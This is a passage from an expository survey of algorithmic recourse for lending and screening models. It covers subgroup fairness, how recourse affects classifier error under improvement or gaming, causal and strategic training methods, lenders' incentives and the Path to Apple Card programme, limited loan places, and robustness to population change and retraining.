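Comparing two large groups can miss gaps within subgroups if those gaps run in opposite directions. In an audit described in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (2023), getting married changed the decision for about 70% of women in a subgroup of unmarried white people in their forties, while the men had no qualifying action. Few people would consider marriage a reasonable way to qualify. Among married white clerical workers, the audit found bias against women, and men could succeed by working overtime and becoming managers. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) adds that groups should have the same number of workable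 actions. This matters because someone with only one option has no recourse if they turn out to be unable to take it.

### Which fairness aims a guarantee serves

A universal recourse guarantee gives every group equal access to recourse under the stated action sets, but a guarantee for 95% of people could exclude half of a group that makes up 10% of applicants. Some training methods make this more likely. For instance, Kanamori and colleagues' greedy relabelling of tree leaves may leave a small group until last if including it would reduce accuracy too much.

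The lender can fix this by testing each group separately. To claim that at least 95% of people in each of two groups have recourse, with 95% confidence in both claims together, it must sample at least 72 people from each group, and more if anyone sampled lacks recourse.

Neither kind of guarantee equalises effort within the cost budget, or makes approval and error rates equal. Either kind can even make those rates less equal. Suppose the invented lender wants everyone to have recourse for at most 3,000, and lowers its threshold from 12 to 10. Denied members of group B, who score 7, can now qualify by saving 3,000. Everyone previously denied in group A scores 11, so the lender now approves them all. Approval rates, which were 60% in both groups, are now 100% in group A and 60% in group B. Nobody is further from approval than before, and the most anyone has to save has fallen from 5,000 to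 3,000, but only members of group B still have to save.

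## What happens to accuracy and outcomes when people act on recourse

Providing recourse can make a lender's model less accurate at two points. During training, the lender accepts more errors so that more people can reach approval, and it can measure this loss on old records before anybody applies. Accuracy can fall again later, when applicants have changed their features and the model judges them again. Ross and colleagues reported accuracy only for people who hadn't acted yet, so their figures cover only the first loss.

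The size of the second drawback depends on whether people's actions are *improvement*, which raises their true chance of a good outcome, or *gaming*, which changes only the prediction. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that admits visitors without a recent Covid test if a model rates them as low-risk. A visitor can get vaccinated, which lowers the real risk of infection, or take cough drops, which hide a symptom that the model uses without changing the risk.

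### Why errors rise at the boundary

*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) examines whether a model makes more or fewer errors once people have acted on recourse. At one extreme, the *compliant* case, people who change their features become as likely to repay as those who already had those features. At the other, the *defiant* case, their chance of repaying stays the same. "Defiant" doesn't imply bad faith, since someone can honestly follow a lender's advice and be no more likely to repay. A mixture of the two cases gives results in between.

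Their first theorem concerns the most accurate possible classifier, which approves everyone whose chance of repaying is at least 50%. They assume that larger changes take more effort, so people make the smallest change that works and stop exactly at the boundary, where the chance is 50%. Consider a denied applicant with a 20% chance of repaying:

- Before she acts, denying her is wrong 20% of the time.
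- In the compliant case, she reaches the boundary and her chance rises to 50%, so approving her is wrong 50% of the time.
- In the defiant case, her chance is still 20%, so approving her is wrong 80% of the time.

For a denied person with a chance $p$ of repaying, the expected error rises by $\tfrac12 - p$ in the compliant case and by $1 - 2p$ in the defiant case. Both increases are positive because the classifier only denies people whose $p$ is below one half. So the total error rises no matter which denied people act, and gaming adds twice as much error as real change that stops at the boundary.

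In the paper's main example, repayers and defaulters are equally common. Each group's two features follow a bell curve, centred on $(1, 1)$ for repayers and $(-1, -1)$ for defaulters. The best classifier is wrong about 12% of the time, which Fokkema and colleagues round to 0.1. If everyone it denies then acts on recourse, it approves everybody.

| Per 100 people | Before anyone acts | After, compliant case | After, defiant case |
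|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, repay | 44 | 69 | 50 |
| Approved, default | 6 | 31 | 50 |
| Denied, would have repaid | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total errors | 12 | 31 | 50 |

Fokkema and colleagues extend the theorem to imperfect classifiers. In the defiant case, error rises if and only if most of the denied people who act would have defaulted. In the compliant case, error is guaranteed to rise if the share who would have defaulted exceeds half by a large enough margin. The required margin grows as the chance of repaying at the model's boundary gets further from 50%.

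### Tests on artificial and real data

They then tested ten classifiers on three artificial datasets, assuming the compliant case. On two of the datasets, error rose for all ten, in one case from 3% to 26%. On the third, which consists of two rings, one inside the other, the error of logistic regression fell from 52% to 36%. Its straight-line boundary can't separate the rings, so it initially misclassified about half the people. Moving denied people from the outer ring onto that boundary put many of them inside the inner ring, where most people have the good outcome.

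With real data, nobody knows what would have happened to people if they had acted on recourse. Fokkema and colleagues therefore fitted a separate model to most of the records and used its probabilities to simulate the outcomes. The table shows error rates on the Adult census data before and after recourse, for three methods of finding actions.

| Model | Wachter and colleagues' method | Growing Spheres | CoGS |
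|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 21% → 30% | 22% → 33% | 21% → 35% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 15% → 5% | 15% → 17% | 16% → 35% |
| Single decision tree | 25% → 23% | 24% → 46% | 24% → 46% |
| Naive Bayes | 18% → 76% | 18% → 77% | 18% → 81% |
| Largest neural network | 16% → 38% | 16% → 34% | 15% → 38% |

The naive Bayes result is the most alarming. About 76% of people in these data have the unfavourable label, so approving everyone without improving anyone's chances would give the same 76% error rate. The error was this high even though the simulation assumed that people who changed their features took on the chances of a favourable outcome that go with the new features.

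The improvement for gradient-boosted trees, from 15% to 5% error, occurred with only one of the three search methods. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that exceptions arise when a model is barely more accurate than guessing for the people it denies. That can't explain this exception, because at 15% error on such data, most of the model's denials must be correct. A more likely reason is that a tree's score moves in jumps, so a person who crosses a split can land well past the 50% mark instead of on it. The simulated outcomes also came from a gradient-boosted model, which may have given high scores to the same features as the deployed model.

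On home-equity loans, error rose in most cases, for instance from 27% to 40% for logistic regression with Wachter and colleagues' method. On Give Me Some Credit, error often fell, including from 17% to 5% for logistic regression. Only 7% of people in that dataset default, so the model's initial 17% error was higher than the 7% that would result from approving everyone.

### How a lender can cancel the effect

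A lender that expects people to act can raise its threshold to compensate. Suppose the invented lender, which approves scores of 12 or more, knows that applicants will save up to 2,000 more if that gets them the loan, so it raises its threshold to 14. Applicants who score between 12 and 14 used to get the loan at once and now have to save first. Applicants below 12 can't reach 14, so they don't save more. The lender therefore approves the same people it would have approved at 12 if nobody had been able to act.

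Fokkema and colleagues prove that in the defiant case no strategy beats this one. The lender's lowest achievable error is the same with or without recourse, so the applicants' extra effort achieves nothing. In the compliant case, the shift can reduce error, because people have to become safer borrowers to get a loan they would have got anyway. Their theorems show a benefit from recourse only in this case. The proofs assume that the family of models includes the shifted version, as linear models do, and that the lender knows how far people will go to get a loan.

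Fokkema and colleagues don't consider a lender that must also guarantee recourse. A guarantee can prevent the shift, depending on which rate it covers. Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants score at least 12, including 20 who score below 14, and that another 15 score between 10 and 12. At a threshold of 12, the recourse rate among all applicants is 75%, because the lender approves 60 people and 15 more have recourse. At a threshold of 14, the rate drops to 60%, so a lender that had to guarantee 75% among all applicants couldn't raise the threshold to 14.

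The rate among the denied gives much less protection. It falls only from 38% to 33% in this example, and a stricter threshold can raise it.

### Does more error mean more harm?

Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse in its current form "is not reliably beneficial" and argue that it isn't suitable for broad adoption unless it helps nearly all the time. Their theorems are sound, but this conclusion depends on treating classification error as the measure of harm.

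In the compliant half of the Gaussian example, recourse leads to 50 more loans, of which 25 are repaid and 25 end in default. Classification error treats a correct denial and a repaid loan as equally good, so replacing 44 correct denials with 25 repaid loans raises the error. A lender that earns as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a default would break even on those 50 loans. The 25 people who repay are better off, but the 25 who default may well be worse off, and the rise in error doesn't measure that harm.

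By this measure, a large improvement can also count as harm. Suppose someone's chance of repaying rises from 10% to 85%. Denying them at first had a 10% chance of being wrong, and approving them now has a 15% chance, so error rises. When a denied person acts and is then approved, error falls only if their new chance of repaying is greater than one minus the old one. Someone who starts at 30% has to get past 70%.

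This also limits how much it helps if people go past the boundary instead of stopping at it. A lender could tell applicants to aim past it, and some would overshoot anyway, but a small margin won't reverse the result for people who started with poor chances.

The 50% threshold matters more. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan will want a higher threshold, say 80%. It will then deny an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying, and that denial will be wrong 60% of the time. If her chance of repaying truly rises to 80%, approving her is wrong only 20% of the time, so recourse reduces error. Fokkema and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that their conclusions might change if applicants and lenders valued errors differently, but they leave that case to future work.

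Their result for gaming is harder to dismiss. If the actions don't change anyone's chances of repaying, recourse gives loans to people the lender had good reason to turn down, and the lender then has good reason to raise its threshold. König and colleagues add that a lender commits itself to misclassifying people if it promises to approve those who take such actions. Without that promise, applicants risk wasting their effort because the rule may change. Guaranteed recourse is therefore much easier to defend if the guaranteed actions make applicants more likely to repay.

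### Training with a check on outcomes

An accurate model can lead to harmful recommendations. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Rosenfeld, Ravindranath and colleagues, 2020) describes a doctor whose model of heart-attack risk has a negative weight on alcohol. The doctor might suggest a daily glass of red wine, although the correlation is poor evidence that drinking helps.

Their method, *lookahead regularisation*, predicts a numerical outcome $y$, where higher is better. It assumes that people move their changeable features in whichever direction raises the prediction fastest. The training loss is

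$$\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max(0,\; y_i - \ell'_i),$$

where $\ell'_i$ is the lower end of an interval that should contain person $i$'s outcome after they act, with a chosen level of confidence. If someone's outcome is now 10 and the interval after acting is 9 to 15, the penalty is 1. If it is 10.5 to 13, there is no penalty. Training therefore favours models that lead people to safe gains over models that lead them to larger but uncertain ones.

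A second model supplies the intervals because a predictor that supplied its own could reduce the penalty just by predicting high outcomes where it had no data. The second model trains on the original records, with more weight on those that resemble people who have already acted.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested lookahead regularisation on wine data, with chemical properties as features and quality as the outcome. They used a separate model, fitted to all the data, to estimate the true effect of each change. When only some properties could change, following the most accurate ordinary model made the wine worse on average, and only about 40% of wines improved. With lookahead regularisation, all of them improved, with little or no loss of accuracy.

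The method doesn't need a causal graph, but it assumes that features determine outcomes the same way before and after people act. This is the compliant case again, and Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that existing records can't confirm that it holds. The method also failed in a simulation where people's features changed so much that the data gave no guide to the resulting outcomes. Because the method has no approval threshold, it can't ensure that a denied person gets approved.

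### Separating improvable features from the rest

Chen and colleagues divide the features that people can change into improvable ones, which affect the true outcome, and manipulable ones, which don't. If nobody knows what effect a feature has, they treat it as manipulable. They train a linear classifier to minimise

$$\text{error after pure gaming} + \lambda \times \text{share not approved after pure improvement}.$$

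In the first term people change only manipulable features, and in the second only improvable ones. As in Levanon and Rosenfeld's method, people act only if approval is worth the effort.

Real applicants would change both improvable and manipulable features. Chen and colleagues prove that if a linear classifier puts any weight on a manipulable feature, nearly everyone who acts will change it, because the action that takes the least effort spreads the change over all the useful features. Under the experiments' assumptions about how hard each feature is to change, and with equal weights, people would change a manipulable feature five times as much as an improvable one.

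The table compares an ordinary logistic regression (first figure) with their method (second figure). The last column gives the share of people with the unfavourable label whom the model would approve if they changed only improvable features.

| Dataset | Error before anyone acts | Error after pure gaming | Approved through improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 29.5% → 29.6% | 34.7% → 29.4% | 43.7% → 55.5% |
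| Adult | 23.1% → 27.2% | 49.2% → 29.0% | 26.0% → 52.1% |
| German credit | 30.9% → 34.7% | 39.3% → 34.2% | 31.7% → 53.0% |
| Spam | 7.1% → 14.4% | 38.9% → 14.7% | 27.5% → 39.8% |

On the credit-card data, the benefits have almost no downside. On the other datasets, the lender makes more errors at first but far fewer if people try to game the model.

On the Adult dataset, the simpler approach of leaving out the manipulable features produced more improvement than Chen and colleagues' method, although they describe theirs as producing the most on all four datasets. The simpler approach let 61.7% of people qualify through improvement, but that figure varied a lot between runs, and error before anyone acted rose to 33.6%. On the spam dataset, the same approach had an error of only 10.2% after gaming, because the classifier no longer used any features that people could game.

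The improvement figures also measure how often people could gain approval by changing features that the researchers had classed as improvable, such as education. Nobody observed whether those people would then have repaid. Raising $\lambda$ makes such approvals more common but doesn't guarantee any particular rate, and a very large $\lambda$ produces a model that approves everyone.

### Recommending only improvements

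König and colleagues leave the model mostly alone and change the recommendation. Their method looks for the cheapest action $a$ that makes a good outcome likely enough:

$$\min_a \; \text{cost}(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{good outcome after } a) \ge \gamma.$$

The constraint doesn't require approval. They argue that also requiring it would either add nothing or deny someone a real improvement that the model failed to detect.

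Approval usually follows if the model is accurate about people who have acted. Suppose its scores are correct on average, so that the average score after the action is $\gamma$, and let $\eta$ be the chance of approval at a threshold $t$. Approved people score at most 1 and denied people at most $t$, so $\gamma \le \eta + (1 - \eta)\,t$. Rearranging gives

$$\eta \ge \frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, the chance of approval is at least 90% at a threshold of 0.5 and at least 75% at a threshold of 0.8.

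A high $\gamma$ also avoids most of the error that Fokkema and colleagues warn about, because it moves people well past the decision boundary. At $\gamma = 0.95$ and a threshold of 0.5, an accurate model is wrong about at most 5% of the people who have acted. For anyone who was denied despite having more than a 5% chance of a good outcome, this is a lower error rate than before they acted.

The difficulty is predicting what an action will do. One version of the method requires a full structural causal model and predicts the effect for the individual. The other requires only a graph of which variables affect which, provided there are no hidden common causes, but it predicts the average effect for people who share the features that the action doesn't change. For instance, a hospital visitor might learn how much vaccination helps people in their postcode, but not how much it helps people with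 their symptoms.

König and colleagues tested the method on four simulated datasets in which they knew the true causes. In the three where gaming was possible, standard counterfactual explanations and an earlier causal method produced almost no improvement. When a model rated job applicants as unskilled programmers, both suggested changes to their GitHub profiles, such as adding more commits. The new method suggested getting a degree or gaining experience, which takes more effort but makes people better programmers.

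In the fourth dataset, every feature was a cause of the outcome, so gaming was impossible. The earlier causal method still led to improvement only about half the time, because it moved people only as far as the 50% boundary.

The recommendations also lasted longer. When the researchers refitted the models on the same data, the new versions usually rejected people who had followed the older methods' advice. But they accepted people who had really improved nearly as often as the original models did. All the tests assumed correct causal knowledge, which lenders rarely have.

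Gaming might help a lender acquire that knowledge. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) concludes that people's strategic responses can help reveal what determines the outcomes, and therefore which incentives lead to improvement. The lender would still have to accept some gaming while it learns.

### Retraining until the model settles

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) considers a lender that retrains its model on people who have acted on recourse. The new model leads people to act differently, so the lender has to retrain again, and the cycle repeats. The paper looks for a *stable* model, which stays exactly the same when the lender retrains it on data from people who have responded to it.

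Their model is a linear score with weights $w$, and each person takes the action that best trades a higher score against its cost. A causal graph with a strength on every link says how an action spreads. In one of their test settings, an extra unit of education raises income by 0.5, and each unit of income raises savings by 1.5, so the education also adds 0.75 to savings. A second set of numbers says how much each action changes the true outcome. The algorithm has three steps:

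1. Work out how people would respond to the current weights.
2. Shift everyone's features and outcomes accordingly.
3. Refit the weights to the shifted data, and repeat until they stop changing.

The full refitting procedure provably settles if people can't change too much in response to the model. The proven limit is about 100 million times stricter than some settings that worked in practice. On real credit-card data, the procedure settled every time. On simulated loan data, it failed when people responded strongly, although a version with smaller steps continued to make progress.

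The stable models predicted outcomes better than a model that ignored people's responses, and the advantage grew as people responded more strongly. Avasarala and colleagues also state that their approach reduces incentives to game, but the experiments measure prediction error and the sizes of people's changes, not how much of the change was gaming. In the simulated test, the loan score formula, as printed, generally gives lower scores as income and savings rise. This may be a misprint. If it isn't, the test rewarded the wrong changes.

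### The same person under different circumstances

Even a correct causal model can't predict exactly what will happen when someone tries again. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a student who fails an exam and goes to office hours before retaking it. Her ability is the same on both occasions, but her sleep and stress may differ. The paper therefore looks for the least demanding action that leads to a favourable decision with at least a chosen probability, given what the first attempt revealed about the person.

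That probability depends heavily on what the adviser knows. In their example, a student who scored 0 needs 1 to pass, and office hours add 1. Judging from her score alone, her chance of passing the second time is 50%. If the adviser also knew that her ability was one standard deviation above average, and that bad luck with sleep and stress had pulled her down, the chance would be about 92%. (The paper gives 76%, but it counts ability once where its own formula counts it twice.)

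Another of their examples shows how recourse can disappear once an auditor accounts for causes. A lender approves people whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5, so it looks as though raising her income by 0.5 would be enough. But if her spending goes up by $\alpha$ for each unit of extra income, she needs

$$\frac{0.5}{1 - \alpha}$$

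more income. With $\alpha = 0.5$ she has to earn a full unit more. If $\alpha$ is 1 or higher, no raise will ever be enough.

Records and experiments may not be enough to determine whether an action will succeed for a particular person. Plečko and colleagues construct two causal models that produce identical records and experimental results, even though the same action succeeds for a particular person under one model and fails under the other. Records of the same people before and after they act could distinguish the models if the people's hidden circumstances stayed the same. The researchers call these paired records *recourse data* and develop methods for learning from them. Without such data, they have to assume that circumstances vary after the action as they did before, and that a particular formula describes how a person's two results are related.

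Training methods that guarantee recourse aim for a favorable decision from the model, whether or not the true outcome improves. If a hospital used a model to screen visitors for illness, a sick visitor who got in by taking cough drops to hide a cough would count as a success.

### Combining improvement with a guarantee

None of these five methods guarantees that everyone, or a stated share of people, has a path to approval.

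| Method | What it aims for | Causal knowledge it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Better outcomes after people follow the model | No graph, but features must affect outcomes as they did before |
| Chen and colleagues | Few errors after gaming, and approval through improvement | Which features are improvable |
| König and colleagues | The cheapest action that makes a good outcome likely | All the causal equations, or a graph and no hidden common causes |
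| Avasarala and colleagues | A linear score that stays accurate after people act | A graph with strengths, and the effect of each action on the outcome |
| Plečko and colleagues | The cheapest action that makes approval likely | A graph and no hidden common causes, plus assumptions or paired records |

König and colleagues' method comes closest, because anyone who receives a recommendation also gets a minimum chance of approval. But a person receives no recommendation if no action raises their chance of a good outcome to $\gamma$.

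A lender could combine the two aims by changing what counts as recourse in its final test. In the earlier example, the lender found an action within the budget for 448 of 500 denied applicants and claimed a recourse rate of at least 87%. Suppose it now counts only actions that lead to approval and also raise the applicant's chance of repaying to at least 80%, and it finds one for 300 of the 500. It can then claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 56% of denied applicants have such an action. This guarantee is more valuable despite the lower rate, because applicants who take these actions would also be likely to repay.

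If the lender is wrong about what makes people repay, the 56% is wrong too. To check that figure, the lender would have to follow people who acted on recourse and see how many repaid.

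## Whether the path stays open: lenders' incentives, limited places and retrained models

A recourse guarantee covers one model on the day the lender tests it, and it ignores what other applicants do. Someone who spends a year paying off debt also needs a lender that wants to give her a way to qualify, a loan that is still available when she finishes, and approval from whatever model the lender is using by then.

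### When it pays a lender to offer recourse

Olckers and Walsh (2026), in *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse*, ask when a profit-seeking lender would choose to offer recourse. In their model, each applicant is either profitable or unprofitable, and the lender sees only a score, the probability $p$ that the applicant is profitable. The lender can approve, reject, or offer recourse by setting a requirement $r$, such as an amount of debt to pay off, and committing to approve anyone who meets it.

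The lender gains from the requirement in two ways. Meeting it makes someone a better customer, which adds $\delta r$ to the lender's profit. It also screens applicants, because it costs unprofitable ones at least as much on average, so they are no more likely to finish. Let $q_H$ and $q_L$ be the chances that profitable and unprofitable applicants finish, $a_H$ the profit on the first kind and $a_L$ the loss on the second. The expected profit from an offer is

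$$p\,q_H\,(a_H + \delta r) \;-\; (1-p)\,q_L\,(a_L - \delta r).$$

In the paper's example, $a_H = 1$, $a_L = 1.5$, $\delta = 0.15$, and the requirement $r$ can't exceed 2.8. Approval is worth 5 to an applicant. Meeting the requirement costs a profitable applicant $r$ and an unprofitable one $1.2r$, plus a random personal cost between 0 and 10. Applicants finish only if their total cost is at most 5. At the strictest requirement, $r = 2.8$, 22% of profitable applicants and 16.4% of unprofitable ones finish.

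The table applies these numbers to four applicants.

| Chance of being profitable | Profit if approved outright | Profit from the best offer | Lender's choice | Choice if it couldn't offer recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.75 | −0.03 | Reject | Reject |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.07 | Offer recourse | Reject |
| 62% | 0.05 | 0.13 | Offer recourse | Approve |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.18 | Approve | Approve |

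Under the best policy, the lender rejects everyone below 36.2%, offers recourse between 36.2% and 66.1%, and approves everyone above that. For the applicant at 30%, an offer has an expected gain of $0.3 \times 0.22 \times 1.42 \approx 0.094$ from the chance that she is profitable and finishes, but an expected loss of $0.7 \times 0.164 \times 1.08 \approx 0.124$ from the chance that she is unprofitable and finishes. The lender therefore has no financial reason to offer her recourse, even though the moral case for it includes her.

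Olckers and Walsh prove that the lender stops rejecting people altogether only if some requirement either improves unprofitable applicants enough to cover the loss on them or is so demanding that none of them would complete it. In the example, the first would take a requirement of 10 and the second about 4.2, both above the limit. Even if the lender could demand 4.2, only 8% of profitable applicants would complete it, so offering recourse to everyone would help very few people.

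Recourse leaves the applicant at 62% worse off. Without it, the lender would have approved her at once. Now she has to meet a requirement, and there is only about a 23% chance that she will find doing so worthwhile. More effective recourse doesn't necessarily help people like her. If each unit of the requirement adds more to profit, the lender offers recourse to more people, including some it used to reject and some it used to approve. Among people who already had offers, it lowers the requirement for someone at 60% but raises it for someone at 65%.

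The result depends on there being only one lender. A rival that approved the 62% applicant outright would win her business. Olckers and Walsh leave competition to future work, and they also leave open what would happen if recourse were mandatory. A regulator could set a minimum level of access or a maximum requirement, but lenders might respond by tightening their initial screening.

In this model, the lender also knows each applicant's true chance of being profitable. A real lender has to estimate it, and can't learn from people it never approves. If the applicant estimated at 30% belongs to a group whose true figure is 45%, an offer could be a cheap way to find out, because the lender expects to lose only 0.03. The model leaves out this benefit, so it probably understates how many offers a far-sighted lender would make.

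Lenders may have another reason to withhold recourse. Olckers and Walsh cite work by Yatong Chen, Andrew Estornell and others, who show that advice to one applicant can reveal to others how to manipulate the classifier.

### Path to Apple Card

Olckers and Walsh's real-world example is Path to Apple Card, a programme for people whose credit card applications have failed. It began in June 2020 as an optional programme that could run for four months, according to MacRumors' *Apple Launches 'Path to Apple Card' Program to Help Declined Applicants Get Approved* (2020).

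Apple says that Goldman Sachs, which issues the card, may invite a declined applicant to enrol if it decides that they could qualify after completing personalised steps. These can include making all required payments on time, reducing card and personal-loan debt to a set figure, and resolving overdue balances. A bankruptcy, a repossession or a new account in collections ends the programme for that person. Olckers and Walsh quote one applicant who had to pay off a card in collections and cut card debt from over $4,000 to under $670 in four months.

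People who finish the programme receive an invitation to reapply, valid for 14 days. After that, the bank may judge them by its standard criteria instead of the programme's requirements. Approval isn't certain even within the 14 days, because a fall in income or a rise in monthly payments may affect the decision.

The programme resembles the middle band of the threshold policy, because the bank invites only people it thinks could qualify. Declined applicants can reapply without an invitation, but Apple warns they might receive the same decision.

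The only public figure on the results comes from Apple (2024), which announced in January of that year that over 200,000 people had gained approval after enrolling and following the steps. This shows that recourse can work on a large scale, although it is equivalent to only about 1.7% of the card's 12 million users at the time. Apple didn't say how many people enrolled, so the success rate could be 80% (if 250,000 did) or 20% (if a million did). It also gave no repayment figures and no comparison with similar people outside the programme, some of whom may have qualified later anyway.

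In November 2026, JPMorgan Chase was preparing to take over as the card's issuer, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Plans Card Succession as Allison Beer Prepares to Leave*. A new issuer could use different criteria, so a change of lender can affect an applicant in the same way as a change of model.

### When there aren't enough places

Suppose a lender has money for 40 loans and 100 people apply. The 40 it approves all score above 12, and it tells 20 of the others that they need a score of 12. If all 20 reach exactly 12 and the original 40 apply again, the lender approves the same 40 people and denies the 20 again. The advice would have been right if the lender had kept its threshold at 12, but that would have required making 60 loans.

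Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, studies this problem with a fixed scoring model and a fixed share of places. After people act, the lender moves its threshold so that it approves the same share as before. Jabbari's method chooses whom to advise and what score each person should aim for, by minimising

$$\text{average cost} - \lambda \times \text{share of denied people who then get a place}.$$

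Both averages include everyone the lender first denied. With places for 40% of applicants, the share of them approved in the next round can't exceed two-thirds, because 60 of every 100 applicants were denied and there are only 40 places. To reach that limit, the lender would have to displace everyone it originally approved. A lender with fixed capacity therefore can't approve every denied person in the next round, even if it guarantees each of them recourse.

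Jabbari tested the method on four real datasets and two artificial ones. Telling people to reach the old threshold cost them effort but hardly improved their chances over doing nothing. Giving everyone the same higher target worked better, and usually offered the best value when the aim was a low or moderate success rate. Personal targets achieved the highest success rates, but at a higher cost. At one setting, they required changes averaging 0.70 to 0.75 units, close to the budget of 0.75, compared with 0.51 to 0.58 for a common target. (A unit is roughly one standard deviation in a single feature.)

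Larger budgets raised the success rate, though not always efficiently. On Californian income records, raising the budget from 0.25 to 1.5 increased the success rate from 9.6% to 51.4%, while the average cost rose from 0.05 to 1.11. At the larger budget, a common target achieved about the same success rate at an average cost of 0.61.

The method saves effort partly by giving no advice to some people who could have reached the old threshold. In one artificial dataset, advising all of them raised the average effort by half, from 0.148 to 0.223, but raised the success rate only from 13.9% to 14.4%. Withholding advice is a sensible way to avoid wasted effort, but it leaves some people without a path. On the Adult records, the method advised 84% of eligible men and 67% of eligible women, and the success rate rose by 23 percentage points for men and 11 for women.

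These success rates also leave out the people who lose their places. The number of approvals is fixed, so whenever a denied person succeeds, someone the lender would have approved is turned down. The lender may still benefit if the newcomer really is a better borrower, but the total number of people approved does not rise.

Several lenders may together have enough places for everyone, but too many at one lender and too few at another. Suppose two lenders have one place each. Ann needs to save 1,000 more to qualify with the first lender or 2,000 more to qualify with the second. Ben needs 1,000 more for the first or 5,000 more for the second. If they are advised separately, both will be told to apply to the first lender, which can take only one of them. The workable plan that requires the least extra saving is for Ben to apply to the first lender and Ann to the second, for a total of 3,000.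 If the first lender had both places, the total would fall to 2,000.

Khotanlou and colleagues solve this matching problem for many applicants and lenders. They convert each cost $c$ into a benefit $e^{-\gamma c}$, which is larger when the cost is lower, and choose the matches with the highest total benefit. In their larger tests, 15 simulated lenders had 200 places for 200 people whom every lender had denied. When the places were unevenly spread among lenders, the best matching achieved 84.1% of the ideal benefit on credit records and 83.2% on COMPAS. The ideal benefit is the total if everyone could use the lender with the lowest recourse cost for them.

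Moving places to the lenders that people could reach most easily raised both figures to 100%. A compromise that penalised large moves reached 94.8% and 93.1%. In another COMPAS test, giving more weight to the worst-off applicants doubled the lowest benefit among matched applicants, from about 0.06 to 0.12, and reduced the total benefit by only 3.4%.

These percentages depend on $\gamma$, which the researchers chose, so they don't translate directly into money or effort. The recourse costs were calculated with DiCE, the search tool that often suggested impossible actions in Kothari and colleagues' audit. Above all, the solution needs a central planner who can assign borrowers to lenders and move lending capacity between them. A public agency with several offices could do that, but competing banks have no such planner.

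### When the population changes

Even with enough places and an unchanged model, an applicant's circumstances can change while she works towards approval. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, study this with a causal model in which people's features follow trends such as inflation. They prove that the best action for a group of similar people stays the best if the population's behaviour is stable over time, but may not if there is a trend. They also show that finding the best action for one particular person is impossible unless her future contains no randomness.

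The invented applicant needs a score of 12, and her 4,000 in savings and three years of credit history give her 10. Suppose her credit history is fixed and she plans to save 2,000 over the next year, but rising rent takes 500 of her existing savings. She now has to save 2,500. The earlier safety margin of about 220, which allowed for small errors in her features, wouldn't cover the 500 she lost. De Toni and colleagues prove that for any fixed margin, some trend will eventually make it too small.

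They also bound how much a person's score can change when both the model and the population move. For a linear score with $d$ features, in which no weight or feature is larger than $k$ in size, the bound is

$$\text{average change in score} \le k\sqrt{d}\,\big(\text{average change in weights} + \text{average change in features}\big).$$

(The theorem as printed omits the factor from the second term, but its corollary includes it.) A lender can limit the first part by retraining cautiously but has little control over the second.

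Their remedy replaces the fixed margin with a forecast. The algorithm simulates many versions of the applicant's features on the date she expects to finish, then searches for an action that works even in the least favourable one. In simulations with trends, this advice held up better than advice from existing methods, including ones designed to be robust. But the method depends on a good forecast of how the population will change, so it would fail in an unexpected recession. The lender also has to run it again for each possible finishing date.

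Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, model competition over time. In their simulation, new people apply in every round, the lender accepts a fixed number, and the rest get advice meant to stay valid for $T$ rounds. People may give up, fail to make a change, or wait before reapplying. One part of the system learns by trial and error what score to recommend, and another learns which changes are easiest for people to make.

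*Reliability* is the acceptance rate among people who followed the advice fully and reapplied. *Feasibility* is the share of advised people who managed to do both. Advice to reach the latest threshold had a reliability of only about 40%. The new method could raise this to around 95% by setting higher targets, but fewer people reached them. Extending the advice from one round to five while holding reliability at 95% lowered feasibility further.

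More reliable advice doesn't necessarily help more people succeed. Suppose 100 people receive advice. With an easy target, 50 might finish and 20 of them (40%) get accepted. With a hard target, 20 might finish and 19 of them (95%) get accepted. The hard target wastes much less effort, since only 1 person is rejected after finishing, compared with 30 for the easy target.

Ceccon and colleagues say their recommendations come with guarantees of validity for $T$ rounds. They use the word in a weaker sense than a probabilistic recourse guarantee does, since they measured reliability in simulations and acknowledge that the learning method is not guaranteed to reach a good solution. The lender also makes no commitment, because it still accepts only the highest scorers in each round.

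### When the lender retrains the model

One defence against retraining is to recommend an action that would still work under any model close to the current one. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change*, look for the altered features $x$ that minimise

$$\max_{\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert_p \le \alpha} \; \ell\big(f_{\theta'}(x), 1\big) + \lambda\, c(x, x_0).$$

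Here $\theta$ is the model's weights (not its threshold), $\alpha$ limits how much they can change, $x_0$ is the person's current features, and $c$ is the cost of the action. The change in the weights is the sum of the absolute changes to each weight when $p = 1$, and the largest absolute change to any one weight when $p = \infty$.

For a linear model and $p = 1$, the worst change always puts the whole allowance on one weight, so a model with $d$ features has only $2d$ candidates for the worst model, one increase and one decrease for each weight. The algorithm finds the best action against each candidate and keeps the least demanding one. The paper claims that this works for every $p$ below infinity, but the argument holds only for $p = 1$. If $p = 2$, $\alpha = 1$ and both of a person's features equal 1, changing one weight lowers the score by 1, while spreading the change over both lowers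 it by 1.41. The experiments used $p = 1$, so this error doesn't affect them.

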